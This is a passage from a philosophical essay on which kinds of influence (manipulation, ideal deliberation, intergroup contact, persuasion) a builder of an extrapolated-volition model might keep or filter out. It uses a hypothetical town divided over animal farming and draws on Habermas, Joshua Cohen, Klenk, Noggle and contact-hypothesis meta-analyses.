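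Ordinary judgements give this view some support. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, reports an unpublished experiment he ran with two colleagues, in which people read short descriptions of standard cases. They agreed that the cases were manipulation but differed over whether the victims had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. Klenk instead takes the results to show that people are detecting an injustice common to all the cases. The researchers chose the four answers beforehand, so the results can't show what people would have said in their own words.

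The table compares the accounts. Some entries apply a definition to a case that its author did not discuss.

| Is it manipulation? | Nagging | Peer pressure | Graphic warning | Guilt over a real wrong | Golden Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common judgement | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Usually not | Usually not |
| Reasoning bypassed entirely | No | No | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
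| Hidden influence | No | No | No | No | No |
| Trickery | Sometimes | Rarely | Not if sincere | Not if sincere | Not if sincere |
| Pressure | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| Interference with reasons | Unclear | Often | No | No | No |
| Induced mistake | If the parents act against their own judgement | If the boy acts against his own judgement | No | No | No |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | Usually | Usually | Depends on motive | Depends on motive | Depends on motive |
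| Cluster | To some degree | To some degree | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly |

The mistake account comes closest to common judgement, but only if people who yield to pressure usually do so against their better judgement, and Cohen questions whether they do.

### From definitions to filters

A definition of manipulation can match ordinary speech and still make a poor filter. Most of these accounts require a manipulator who acts intentionally or at least carelessly. Suppose the town gives up meat because each resident sees others doing so. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, notes that leaders can exploit this tendency to follow the crowd, and gives Nazi Germany as an example. But if the fashion spreads without anyone orchestrating it, there is no manipulator, and the filter doesn't exclude the change, even though the residents' reasons may be no better than if a propagandist had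 planned it.

Some philosophers loosen the requirement of intent. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want your way and be reckless about how you get it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to neglectful relatives and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. An algorithm that tries many designs and keeps those that hold users' attention raises the same question, since it may settle on tactics people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. But a fashion that nobody started would not count as manipulation even under a very loose requirement.

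In his 2022 chapter, Klenk analyses manipulation from the perspective of the person influenced. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. He builds on Enoch's later work on adaptive preferences, which people form to suit the few options they have. One example is Vasanti, an Indian woman who came to see abuse as a normal part of a wife's life after years in an abusive marriage. No single manipulator had to plan that belief. But Klenk argues that a hostage who learns to love the piano because there is nothing else in the cellar has not been manipulated, since she might have come to love it in similar circumstances without the kidnapping.

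Used as a filter, this account would catch the effects of an oppressive custom that every account based on intention would miss. It would still admit the fashion for giving up meat, as long as nobody suffered an injustice. The builder would also need a theory of justice. If animals have rights, a child who learns to think of farming as normal may owe that belief to an injustice, but if they have none, she may simply have learned her parents' trade. The builder would therefore again have to answer the question that divides the town before applying the filter.

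Accounts that refer to appropriate emotions or good reasons have the same difficulty, since they must say, for example, how much pity a resident should feel for a calf. Noggle saw this problem in 1996 and considered three ways to define the ideal settings: by an objective standard, by what the target thinks is ideal for herself, or by what the influencer thinks is ideal for her. He chose the last, partly because lying also depends on what the speaker believes, and partly because people can obey a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it.

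These are good reasons when the aim is to judge or guide the influencer, but they matter much less for a filter. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, although he may be doing something worse. A filter built on this definition would keep the fear that the sincere racist spreads but remove the same fear when a cynic spreads it. It would also remove some true beliefs. Suppose a trader in the town wants to sell more beans, so he tells his neighbours facts about how farm animals live that are accurate but that he believes are false. Noggle would call this manipulation because the trader is trying to deceive them, even though their new beliefs are true.

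It makes more sense for a filter to use the target's own ideals. If a resident thinks that pity should follow the facts, and a staged film has made her pity animals that are not suffering, the film has moved her away from her own standard. Judging this requires no view on whether farming is wrong. But the test is only as good as her standard, and a resident who admires contempt for animals would count a speech that increased her contempt as an improvement.

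The mistake account can be divided similarly. A builder can check beliefs against facts and choices against the person's own judgement without first settling a moral dispute. Emotions are much harder to check this way. Both camps might agree on every fact about calves and still disagree about whether a farmer's lack of guilt is a mistake.

Klenk's indifference account would wrongly exclude some well-founded changes of opinion. If the politician's arguments for protecting the environment are good, the voters' new opinion is better founded than their old one, whatever his motive. His motive is a reason to distrust him, and perhaps to look for facts he has left out, but not to discard his arguments.

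The wording of the facts given to the model's residents can also influence their views. People are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% death rate, and there is no obvious neutral wording. Some defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how people meet a choice, argue that deliberate framing is harmless because some framing is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which a man on a crowded train, who can't avoid bumping into people, deliberately bumps a rival off at the wrong stop. Likewise, the builder has to choose some wording but doesn't have to choose the one that favours a particular result. Running the model with both wordings would at least show which views depended on the difference.

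### Reprogramming a person

Philosophers writing about free will usually use "manipulation" to mean something much more drastic. Gorin recalls Alfred Mele's story of Beth, an academic whose dean wants her to work harder. The dean hires psychologists who brainwash her, replacing the values that held her back with those of a tireless scholar. Cases like this are used to support the manipulation argument, according to which, if Beth isn't free, neither is anyone else in a deterministic universe, where causes outside people's control determine everything they do.

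The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation, to distinguish it from ordinary manipulation. A boy who has given in to his friends still has most of his old values, and may later regret what he did because of them. Beth, however, would now judge the change in her values by the new values themselves. Philosophers have done little to work out whether ordinary manipulation is the same thing on a smaller scale.

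The difference matters because the builder could do what the dean did. A filter that looked only at what modelled people do to one another would miss this, whichever account of ordinary manipulation it used. Someone who wrote trust or sympathy for animals directly into the residents, for instance, would be reprogramming them before any of them had spoken to a neighbour. CEV also makes direct changes, as when it reduces Fred's hatred, but that change follows a judgement Fred already held, whereas Beth had no wish to become a different kind of scholar.

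### Is manipulation always wrong?

Hardly any philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. Most people would let an interrogator manipulate a captured terrorist's emotions to find a bomb she has hidden. A more moderate view is that manipulation always counts morally against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, the interrogator acts rightly but should still prefer an honest method if one would work as well.

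Others hold only that manipulation is presumed wrong, and that the presumption sometimes doesn't apply. On this view, a playwright who works on the audience's emotions or a footballer who feints does nothing that needs excusing. Baron combines the two views, holding that the presumption sometimes doesn't apply and that, when it does, other considerations may still outweigh the wrong. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He counts as manipulation much of what makes other people's company bearable, such as calming someone's insecurity by non-rational means. He argues that people think badly of manipulation because they think of the worst examples.

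If the modelled people are only calculations, nobody in the model can be wronged. Even someone who thinks manipulation is always wrong could then allow it in the model, just as she could allow Shakespeare to write Iago. The moderate view would have nothing to weigh, since the model contains no terrorist who could be wronged and no real city to save. If manipulation is only presumptively wrong, the presumption might not apply here, just as it doesn't apply in the theatre. But an audience need not act on the conclusions Othello reaches, whereas the AI would act on what the modelled residents came to want.

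A filter that removed everything Cohen calls manipulation would also remove a good deal of tact and reassurance, along with some of the forces for niceness that Yudkowsky wanted in the model.

Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation is wrong. Renzo thinks it is wrong because it uses a person's reasoning as a mere means to someone else's ends. Sophie Gibert thinks it is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, such as a right not to be deceived. Neither explanation gives a reason to discard the effects of manipulation on a calculation.

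Noggle's 2025 explanation gives a reason to filter manipulation out of the extrapolation, because he thinks manipulation is bad in the way that mistakes are bad, and a modelled resident's mistake could end up in the wishes that the AI carries out. Critics ask whether this explains why people feel violated when they learn that someone has manipulated them. That objection is serious for an account of how people should treat one another, but it matters less for a filter.

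## Argument under ideal conditions of discussion

Instead of listing the influences to keep out, a builder could specify a kind of discussion and keep whatever changes of view happen in it. Ideal deliberation is discussion among free and equal people in which only reasons are meant to decide. Philosophers worked out its conditions mainly to explain what makes laws and moral norms legitimate. Two of the best-known versions come from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the American philosopher Joshua Cohen. (Shlomo Cohen, who writes on manipulation, is a different person.)

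### Habermas's rules of discourse

Habermas uses "discourse" for a special kind of talk. People usually get along on shared understandings, and when someone disputes one of these, they have to stop and give reasons, with the aim of convincing everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes three levels of rules for doing so. The most basic are rules of logic and consistent use of words. Next come sincerity and accountability: you assert only what you believe, and if someone asks, you either justify it or give a reason for declining. The last level protects the discussion from coercion and inequality, so that only the "unforced force of the better argument" is left to move people. Habermas borrowed a sample of rules from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

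1. Everyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. No coercion, internal or external, may prevent a speaker from using these rights.

Habermas finds such rules by looking for performative contradictions, in which what someone says clashes with the act of saying it. The standard example is "It is raining but I don't believe it." Likewise, a resident who argues to the town meeting that nobody may question him asks people to weigh his reasons while denying that they may weigh them. Habermas thinks this test identifies the rules but doesn't prove them.

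Two principles connect the rules to morality. According to the first, which Habermas calls (D), a norm is valid only if everyone affected could approve of it as a participant in such a discussion. According to the second, (U), they must also be able to accept what would follow for everyone's interests if people generally observed the norm, and prefer this to the known alternatives.

Alexy's *Problems of Discourse Theory* (1988) describes a discussion that is ideal in every respect. It has unlimited time, unlimited participation and no constraints. The participants use completely clear language, are completely informed, are able and willing to put themselves in one another's place, and have no prejudices.

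### Joshua Cohen's four conditions

Joshua Cohen (1989), in *Deliberación y legitimidad democrática*, the Spanish translation of his essay on democratic legitimacy, asks what public decisions would look like if equal citizens really justified them to one another. His ideal procedure has four conditions:

- **Free:** Participants consider themselves bound only by the results of their deliberation and by what deliberation requires. No earlier norm or authority limits what they may consider. They also assume that they can act on the result, and they treat having reached it together as a sufficient reason to do so.
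- **Reasoned:** Anyone who makes, defends or criticises a proposal must state reasons, and expects those reasons, and not power, to decide what happens to it.
- **Equal:** The rules give everybody the same standing at every stage. The existing distribution of power and resources also doesn't shape anyone's chance to contribute.
- **Aimed at consensus:** Participants look for reasons that will persuade everyone committed to acting on the result. If they don't find any, they vote, under some form of majority rule.

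Cohen developed this ideal partly in response to John Rawls, who wanted citizens to debate the common good and tried to derive this requirement from fairness. Cohen objects that a system of equal bargaining between interest groups might be just as fair. Unlike bargaining, deliberation helps to form what people want, which is also why it suits a joint extrapolation. But Cohen meant his procedure as a model for real institutions, not as a test of private moral beliefs.

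### The six routes again

The two sets of conditions filter out different ways that the town's residents change their minds about farming animals.

| Route | Habermas's rules | Cohen's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| An argument | Keep | Keep |
| A stay with others | Undecided | Undecided |
| Majority pressure | Stop it if fear silences people; otherwise undecided | Stop |
| An admired speaker | Stop it if she refuses to account for her view; otherwise undecided | Stop |
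| Schooling | Stop it if pupils may not ask questions; undecided for the very young | Stop it if it rests on the teacher's authority; otherwise undecided |
| An all-night meeting | Undecided | Stop |

Under Habermas's rules, the doctor may declare that she has given up meat, and any resident may ask her why. If they all admire her too much to ask, nobody has broken a rule. Cohen requires participants to state their reasons without being asked, and he lets the others reject a proposal that comes without acceptable reasons, even if somebody could have supplied them. A filter based on Cohen's conditions would therefore discard the effect of her announcement, though the residents could still reach the same view if someone gave them acceptable reasons for it.

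Majority pressure is harder to classify under Habermas's third rule. If a woman defends eating meat and then loses her dinner invitations, her neighbours have not prevented her from speaking. A man who stays silent because he fears the same treatment may be internally coerced, but the rule doesn't define internal coercion, and the builder would again have to decide how much pressure is too much. Cohen's second condition avoids this problem because it concerns what decided the matter. If residents changed their view to keep their friends, or gave in at four in the morning, the reasons for and against farming did not decide it.

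Neither set of conditions covers a month with the herding family, because the stay is not a contribution to a discussion. The guest can describe afterwards what she saw, and the herders can speak about their needs under the second rule. But Alexy's ideal participants can already put themselves in anyone's place, and Habermas relies on a similar ability, which he calls "ideal role taking" after the philosopher George Herbert Mead. Real people might acquire this ability only by living with others. A builder who excluded the stay would therefore have to give the residents its benefits directly.

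The rules of ideal discussion are hard to apply to schooling because they require people who can already use them. A five-year-old is free to question her teacher's claim that farming is cruel, but she may not know what to ask.

Consensus is a sensible aim for discussion but a poor test of which changes to keep. If the builder kept only the changes on which all 100 residents ended up agreeing, a change that 95 of them made because of an excellent argument would be discarded. Cohen's majority vote doesn't help much either, because a vote can settle whether the town closes its slaughterhouse without changing the minds of those who want it open.

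The norm also affects the cattle, as much as it affects anybody, but under Habermas's first rule only those who can speak and act may take part. He allows participants to speak for the absent by imagining their point of view, so a resident could speak for a calf. But the town is divided partly over how much a calf's interests matter, and the rules don't specify how much weight the residents should give its advocate.

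The builder of a model can remove inequalities of power directly, but real institutions have to do it by other means. Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) includes a passage arguing that people who can leave without losing anything have little reason to accept the discipline of joint reasoning. For instance, a firm that can move its investment abroad is unlikely to argue patiently with its workers about labour standards. Similarly, a modelled landowner who could take his herd to the next valley might ignore the meeting, even if every rule of discussion were in force.

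### Why the result might have authority

Agreement reached in this way might carry authority because it gives each person reasons she can accept. A resident who loses an argument about cattle, rather than being shouted down, can see why she lost. This defence doesn't assume that anyone already knows the right answer. Habermas (1998) asks whether a morality of equal respect can still count as knowledge now that its religious foundation has collapsed, and he explores (D) as part of an answer.

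Another defence is that discussion exposes mistakes. David Estlund, in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (2006), treats ideal deliberation as an epistemic device, a way for people to reach correct answers together. If a farmer says that cows forget their calves within an hour, someone who has kept cows can correct him, provided she is present and allowed to speak. On Estlund's approach, an answer can be correct independently of the discussion. This avoids Enoch's objection to idealizing when there is no fact to be accurate about, but someone still has to show that ideal deliberation helps people reach correct answers to moral questions.

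Alexy tries to take a position between these. He holds that a norm is correct because it has survived the procedure, not because people agree on it, since everyone could agree and be wrong. This assumes that people can generally tell good reasons from bad ones, so critics asked why good reasons aren't enough without the procedure. Alexy answers that practical questions concern people's interests, and each person has the final say on how to interpret her own. A reason that looks good from outside may fail when the person it concerns explains what she needs. On this view, nobody could work out the town's answer just by studying cattle farming.

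Habermas hoped to derive (U) from the rules of discourse and a modest idea of what justifying a norm involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of his critics thinks the derivation works, and hardly any of his followers do. He later presented (U) more cautiously, as a hypothesis that best explains how people justify norms. A builder can still think that open questioning reveals errors, but she can't claim that the logic of conversation alone proves the filter right.

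### Predicting a conversation

The residents never hold an ideal discussion, so the model has to estimate how it would go. Alexy acknowledges that no method exists for predicting what real people would do under such unreal conditions, so nobody can guarantee that they would agree or rule it out. The ideal participants would also have to be immortal to use their unlimited time, and he points out that someone could live forever and still learn little.

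Someone who asks what an ideal discussion among many people would produce has to imagine that discussion alone. Alexy thinks the answer is uncertain but not worthless, since everyday life, literature and science contain a great deal of evidence about how people argue and how they come to see their interests differently. A powerful AI would have much more of this evidence, but it would still be guessing how a particular person would reinterpret her own interests, and Alexy gives her the final say on that.

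One critic of Habermas argues that if a single well-informed mind can imagine everybody's point of view, it is unclear what a real dialogue adds. Christopher McMahon distinguishes two ways to understand the dialogue. In the first, each person judges independently which norm suits everyone, and the group then compares the judgements. In the second, they make a single judgement together, with nobody judging until all the others have. McMahon thinks the second version is incoherent because it leaves each participant no reason to judge from her own perspective. The first version is easier to model. The residents can influence one another in conversation, and the model then records what each of them thinks.

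*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a 2024 paper by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, reports an experiment with a system called the Habermas Machine. The system predicted some of the participants' judgements, but it got their opinions and criticisms directly from living people. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a social or political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might share, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, to choose one statement. The members then criticised it, and the system wrote a revised version.

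The studies had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in about 56% of comparisons, and found the machine's statements clearer and less biased. Groups were often less divided afterwards, and the researchers replicated the main findings with a demographically representative UK sample. The underlying language model is now old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about the limits of such systems.

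The machine's predictions were provisional, because the members could reject a statement that misrepresented them. An AI running a joint extrapolation could question the extrapolated residents only by simulating them again. The members also wrote to the system rather than to one another, so a louder or more popular member could not wear the others down. This brings the procedure closer to Cohen's conditions, but it leaves out the interaction between people that Yudkowsky wanted the model to include. Members could also approve a statement without changing their values. A farmer and a vegan might both sign "animals should not suffer needlessly" while disagreeing about nearly everything that follows.

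### When both answers survive

Suppose the residents discuss farming under perfect conditions for as long as they like and still disagree. Alexy defines a norm as correct if and only if it can result from the procedure. If some participants end up accepting a norm and others rejecting it, both positions count as correct.

He makes this less paradoxical with a small model. Two people start with incompatible norms and argue until a certain time. If both then accept a norm, it is "discursively necessary", and if both reject it, it is "discursively impossible". If they still disagree, each side's norm is "discursively possible". Two opposed norms can both be possible in this sense without contradiction, since each person's own views must remain consistent and nobody has to hold both.

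These labels fit CEV quite well. An AI might act on norms that turned out to be necessary and leave people free where two norms were merely possible. But Alexy adds that each label depends on the rules, how fully people follow them, who takes part and when the discussion stops. A new argument might overturn even an agreement reached after an endless discussion, unless the participants had somehow considered every possible argument. He keeps the idea of a single correct answer only as a goal that makes continuing the search worthwhile.

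### Who is in the room

Experiments with ordinary groups suggest that who takes part in a discussion matters a great deal. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie report on 63 Colorado citizens who met in small groups. Some groups came from mostly liberal Boulder and others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Each group discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and members gave their opinions privately before and after.

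The Boulder participants became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs participants became more conservative. Opinions within the groups became more alike, and the gap between the two cities widened. The anonymous answers changed as well, so people were not just displaying loyalty to their neighbours. This is an example of group polarization, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction it already favoured. One explanation is that members of a group that leans one way can think of more arguments for that side. Another is that members want to compare well with the rest of the group.

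The opposite happened in 2019 at America in One Room, a meeting of more than 500 registered voters from across the United States. It was a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a representative sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, and put them in mixed small groups with trained moderators. Participants also question experts from different sides, then answer the survey again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2021) reports that after a long weekend discussing five major issues, Republicans and Democrats had moved closer together on policy and disliked one another considerably less. The researchers compared the participants with a control group that answered the same questions without attending.

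The two studies differed in too many ways to show which feature explains their different results. Voters in the later study met people who disagreed with them, but they also had briefings, moderators, experts and much more time. Either mixing people with opposing views or moderating the discussion might have little effect without the other.

The comparison does show that reason-giving alone doesn't fix the outcome. A group in Boulder could follow Habermas's three rules fully and still polarise. Everyone present could question any assertion, but on some points nobody wanted to. (D) demands more, since it refers to everyone affected, and Alexy's condition of unlimited participation would put Boulder and Colorado Springs in the same discussion. In the town, if the 60 and the 40 discussed farming in separate halls, each camp might become more confident of its view, whereas in mixed groups they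 might converge. The builder has to choose who talks with whom as well as the rules, and she can't do so by asking which arrangement produces the better view of farming.

A group's views can also converge without improving. In a town divided over slavery, a mixed and courteous meeting might have moved abolitionists and slaveholders towards a compromise. A better reason to prefer mixed groups is that their members hear objections they would otherwise have missed. To check whether the objections changed their minds, the builder could give a like-minded group the same objections in writing. If its members then changed their minds to the same degree, the information probably caused the change. If they didn't, the presence of the other side mattered in some further way.

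### Whose idea of a good discussion

Several critics think that Habermas's apparently neutral rules contain contested values. Amy Allen argues that he relies on a theory of modernisation that treats European society as the most advanced stage of a learning process. Feminist critics such as Seyla Benhabib, drawing on the psychologist Carol Gilligan, object that he limits morality to questions of justice and treats care for particular people as a private matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the possible reply that taking another person's perspective already involves attending to her as a particular individual.

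Suppose a herding community leaves moral questions to its elders, and its young people think it shameful to cross-examine them. Habermas's second rule gives the young people a right to question the elders, which they don't want but need not use. A filter built on Cohen's conditions goes further, because it would discard every view they accept on the elders' authority before anyone had discussed whether deference to elders is wise. It would treat the views a city resident accepts from experts in much the same way, unless the builder made an exception, and then the herders could reasonably ask for one too.

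Alexy accepts that some of the rules have moral content and doesn't object, because he thinks a full account of practical reason may include moral content. He also argues that a theorist who started from substantive moral premises would have to defend them, and that her convictions are no more likely to be right than anyone else's. Rules of discussion instead start from the participants' own convictions and let the theorist argue for hers as one participant among many.

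This is a good reason to prefer a few rules to a long list of approved values, but it doesn't make the rules neutral. The builder could reduce the bias by letting the herders challenge the rules themselves, as Cohen lets participants examine the existing system of rights. But the herders would have to make their challenge by arguing, and people who object to arguing with their elders might prefer not to. Equal formal rights also don't prevent speakers from being excluded, or from being ignored because of their style of speech.

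### Unwelcome argument

A widow in the town believes her late husband's dairy farming was decent work. A neighbour calls every Sunday with studies about the suffering of cows. He is sincere, his facts are right and he never raises his voice, so he follows every rule of discourse, but she may still feel he is treating her badly.

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic. This can happen when the persuader acts because he distrusts the other person's ability to manage her own affairs, his action conveys that distrust, and he intrudes on something that is hers to decide. The neighbour might meet all three conditions, particularly if he assumes that she has never thought about cows. The third is less clear, since someone who believes that cows have rights won't regard dairy farming as a private matter.

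Other philosophers accept the phenomenon but explain it differently. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* argues that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will, whereas Tsai appeals to the value of her life. Bondy (2024) argues that if such persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemic paternalism, which means interfering in someone's inquiry for the good of that inquiry. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, instead treats moral persuasion as an essential way of recognising that people can reason. On that view, a neighbour who politely avoided the subject for twenty years might be more disrespectful than one who raised it.

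Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, extends the worry to most political argument. He assumes that people keep many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as loyalty to friends, and also regard those beliefs as evidence of their own good judgement. The persuader then has three choices, and Marshall thinks each is disrespectful unless something else justifies or excuses it:

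- He can ignore the personal reasons, which is insensitive. The neighbour talks about cows as though the widow's marriage had nothing to do with it.
- He can mention them, which is uncivil. He tells her that she believes in dairy farming only because she loved her husband.
- He can work on them quietly, which is manipulative. He remarks that her husband was always kind to animals and would surely have changed his mind by now.

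Marshall's psychological assumption has some support from a large replication he cites, which found that social identity has a robust effect on how well people evaluate evidence. He warns, though, that much research in this area may not hold up. He also doesn't conclude that people should stop arguing, since he thinks persuasion may be justified even when the persuader owes an apology for it, and that full, informed consent can remove the disrespect altogether.

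Even if the neighbour wrongs the widow, a filter can keep what she learned from accurate studies. But if she agreed on the fortieth Sunday only to get her evenings back, the neighbour's persistence changed her mind, and the filter should treat her like the people who gave in at the all-night meeting.

Marshall's account is a bigger problem for the assumption that reasons alone decide. If the widow's belief rests on loyalty, an ideal discussion that removes the influence of loyalty might remove the belief before anyone has argued against it. The builder could say that this corrects a bias, and it probably does if the belief is about how long cows grieve. But if the belief is that her husband's life was worth honouring, loyalty may be part of what she values, and she would have lost the belief without being given a reason to abandon it.

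## Contact with other groups and imagining their lives

Someone who spends a month with a herding family may change her mind about farming, even though rules of discussion don't cover such a stay. She might learn facts, such as how often the cattle fall ill, or find out what it is like to live as the herders do. She might also come to like them. Any of these could change her view a great deal, but they are not equally good reasons for changing it.

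### Facts, experience and liking

Facts are the simplest case, because they can correct a view that depended on a mistake. The guest may have thought that herders routinely beat their cattle, then found that this family doesn't. A report could have told her this, though she might not have believed it.

It is easier to learn facts about a life from a report than to learn what living it is like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having it, such as the taste of a durian. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what you care about most. Having a first child is often both. Paul argues that people can't make such a choice in the usual way, by picturing each outcome and asking which they prefer, because they can't picture one of the outcomes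 and their preferences may change once they reach it. If she is right, "knew more" in CEV must include more than extra facts, because the modelled people would have to live through some things to know them.

The guest may learn in this way what it is like to get up at three in the morning for a calving, or to sell an animal she has fed by hand. This gives her reason to revise any view that depended on what herding is like, such as the view that herders would lose little by changing trades. If she also goes home wanting cattle of her own, that wish is not evidence that keeping cattle is acceptable, because a month with a fishing family might have left her wanting a boat.

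Liking the herders is a reason to treat them kindly, but not a reason to think that they are right. A calf's interests, whatever they are, don't depend on how likable its owner is. Liking the herders can still lead to good reasons, because people tell their friends things they would hide from a stranger, and a guest who despises herders may dismiss everything they say.

The psychologist Paul Bloom goes further in *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he means feeling what you think someone else is feeling, and he compares it to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about a dying girl on a waiting list for treatment. People who had imagined her feelings were much more likely to move her ahead of children with a stronger claim. Bloom prefers compassion guided by reasoning, where compassion means caring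 about people without sharing their feelings. He doesn't object to understanding what others feel, so his argument counts against using shared feelings as a guide but not against the knowledge Paul describes.

The psychologist Jamil Zaki replies that empathy is partly under people's control, so they can learn to extend it to those they used to ignore. Another reply is that someone who felt nothing for slaughterhouse workers might never ask how they live. Bloom could agree that feeling prompts people to ask such questions, but still say it is a poor way to answer them. A builder of the extrapolation could then use sympathy to find questions but not to settle them.

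### Allport's conditions

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed the contact hypothesis in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). It says that people from hostile groups become less prejudiced when they deal with one another under the right conditions. Later psychologists usually list four:

- The groups have equal status in the situation.
- They share a goal.
- They have to cooperate to reach it.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

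A critic of farming meets all four conditions if she mends fences beside a herder for the same wage and with the council's approval, but she meets few of them if she hires a herder to carry her bags.

Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, combined 515 studies and concluded that contact typically reduces prejudice toward the other group as a whole, as well as toward the people met. However, few of the studies were experiments. Most compared people with different amounts of contact, so the result could arise because prejudiced people avoid the other group. Pettigrew and Tropp tested for this and thought it didn't explain their result.

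Three later reviews kept only experiments that assigned contact at random. *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) included only those that measured the outcome after a delay. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) used only preregistered experiments, whose researchers had publicly stated their main outcomes in advance and so couldn't pick the most impressive ones later. *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026) included experiments of both kinds but left out online contact. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

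| Review | Evidence | Average reduction in prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, few of them experiments | 0.43 SD |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 randomized studies | 0.39 SD |
| Lowe | 41 preregistered experiments with 39,623 people | 0.08 SD for contact alone, 0.13 SD for contact combined with something else, such as training |
| Clochard | 61 papers with more than 30,000 people | 0.29 SD overall, 0.15 SD in registered studies |

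If half of a group would otherwise give the friendlier answer to a yes-or-no question, an effect of 0.08 SD would raise the share to 54%, and an effect of 0.39 SD would raise it to about 70%. The lower figures are probably closer to the truth. Among the older experiments, the less precise ones tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if disappointing results went unpublished. Clochard also finds signs of this, but the effect remains clearly positive after he corrects for it.

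Meeting Allport's conditions doesn't seem to guarantee a large effect. In Lowe's review, face-to-face experiments that met all four had slightly smaller effects than the rest. Clochard asked outside raters to judge the designs, and they thought no experiment fully met any condition. The experiments they rated closest to having common goals had smaller effects. These are only correlations, though, and when researchers vary a condition at random, it usually helps. In a Mexican experiment that Lowe describes, people worked on a short task with a supporter of a rival party. They became more tolerant at first whether or not both partners' answers counted equally, but the effect lasted only when the answers counted equally.

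Growing up together takes years, whereas the median programme in Lowe's review involved one hour of contact. Longer programmes aren't clearly more effective. Norwegian soldiers shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, and men who lived with women came to hold more egalitarian views, but the difference had disappeared six months later. Hungarian schools seated pupils of different ethnic groups together for several hundred hours, with no detectable effect on discrimination or friendships. No experiment has lasted nearly as long as a childhood, so a builder who expected growing up together to make the town much more tolerant would be guessing.

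### Teammates and strangers

In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) ran an experiment with amateur Christian football teams whose players had fled the Islamic State. She added three players to each team, choosing at random whether they would be Muslim or Christian. After a two-month league, Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims. But they were not detectably more likely to attend a mixed dinner or use a voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, and they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as before.

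Lowe found something similar in an earlier experiment, which assigned Indian men to cricket teams of one caste or several. Men on mixed teams later chose about 50% more players from other castes for a future match. They also traded and made friends with men of other castes who had not been on their team, but these effects were weaker. Playing against other castes seemed, if anything, to make relations worse, though the estimate was imprecise.

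Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, randomly sampled 849 young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of religious riots. Some took a sixteen-week computer course, in either mixed or single-religion classes, and others took no course. The mixed classes didn't reduce prejudice. In games with real choices about money, men from mixed classes discriminated less than men from single-religion classes, but not much less than men who had taken no course. Most of the gap between the two kinds of class arose because the single-religion classes had made men favour their own group more. Lowe doesn't find this harm in general across the five experiments that allow the comparison, so it may depend on the setting. The result is still a reason not to treat a month among like-minded people as a neutral baseline.

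The reviews differ on how far the effects of contact spread beyond the people met. Clochard finds that contact improves attitudes both to those people and to their whole group. Lowe compares the two effects within the same experiments and finds that the effect on attitudes to the whole group is 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller, although few experiments measured both. For the town, Lowe's result suggests that a guest's opinion of her hosts would change more than her opinion of herders in general.

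These experiments also measured how people regard or treat members of another group, which is different from whether they accept what the group does. A Christian striker can pass to a Muslim winger without changing his mind about Islam. Likewise, the guest might lose every prejudice against herders and still think that herding is wrong. A builder would therefore be wrong to take the loss of prejudice as evidence that the guest now accepts herding.

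### Stories on the doorstep

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments, with 6,869 American voters, on whether a single conversation with a canvasser can change attitudes. In the first, on unauthorized immigrants, some canvassers used only arguments. Others used the same arguments but also told a story about an immigrant, asked about the voter's own experiences and listened without judging. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The conversations with stories reduced hostility by 0.08 SD, and the effect lasted at least four months. Two further experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, found effects of 0.08 and 0.04 SD. One showed that a stranger's story on video could work, and the other that a telephone call could.

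An effect of 0.08 SD is small, but about as large as the average effect of contact in Lowe's review. The effect didn't detectably depend on whether the canvasser belonged to the group under discussion, so briefly meeting a member of the group probably didn't cause it.
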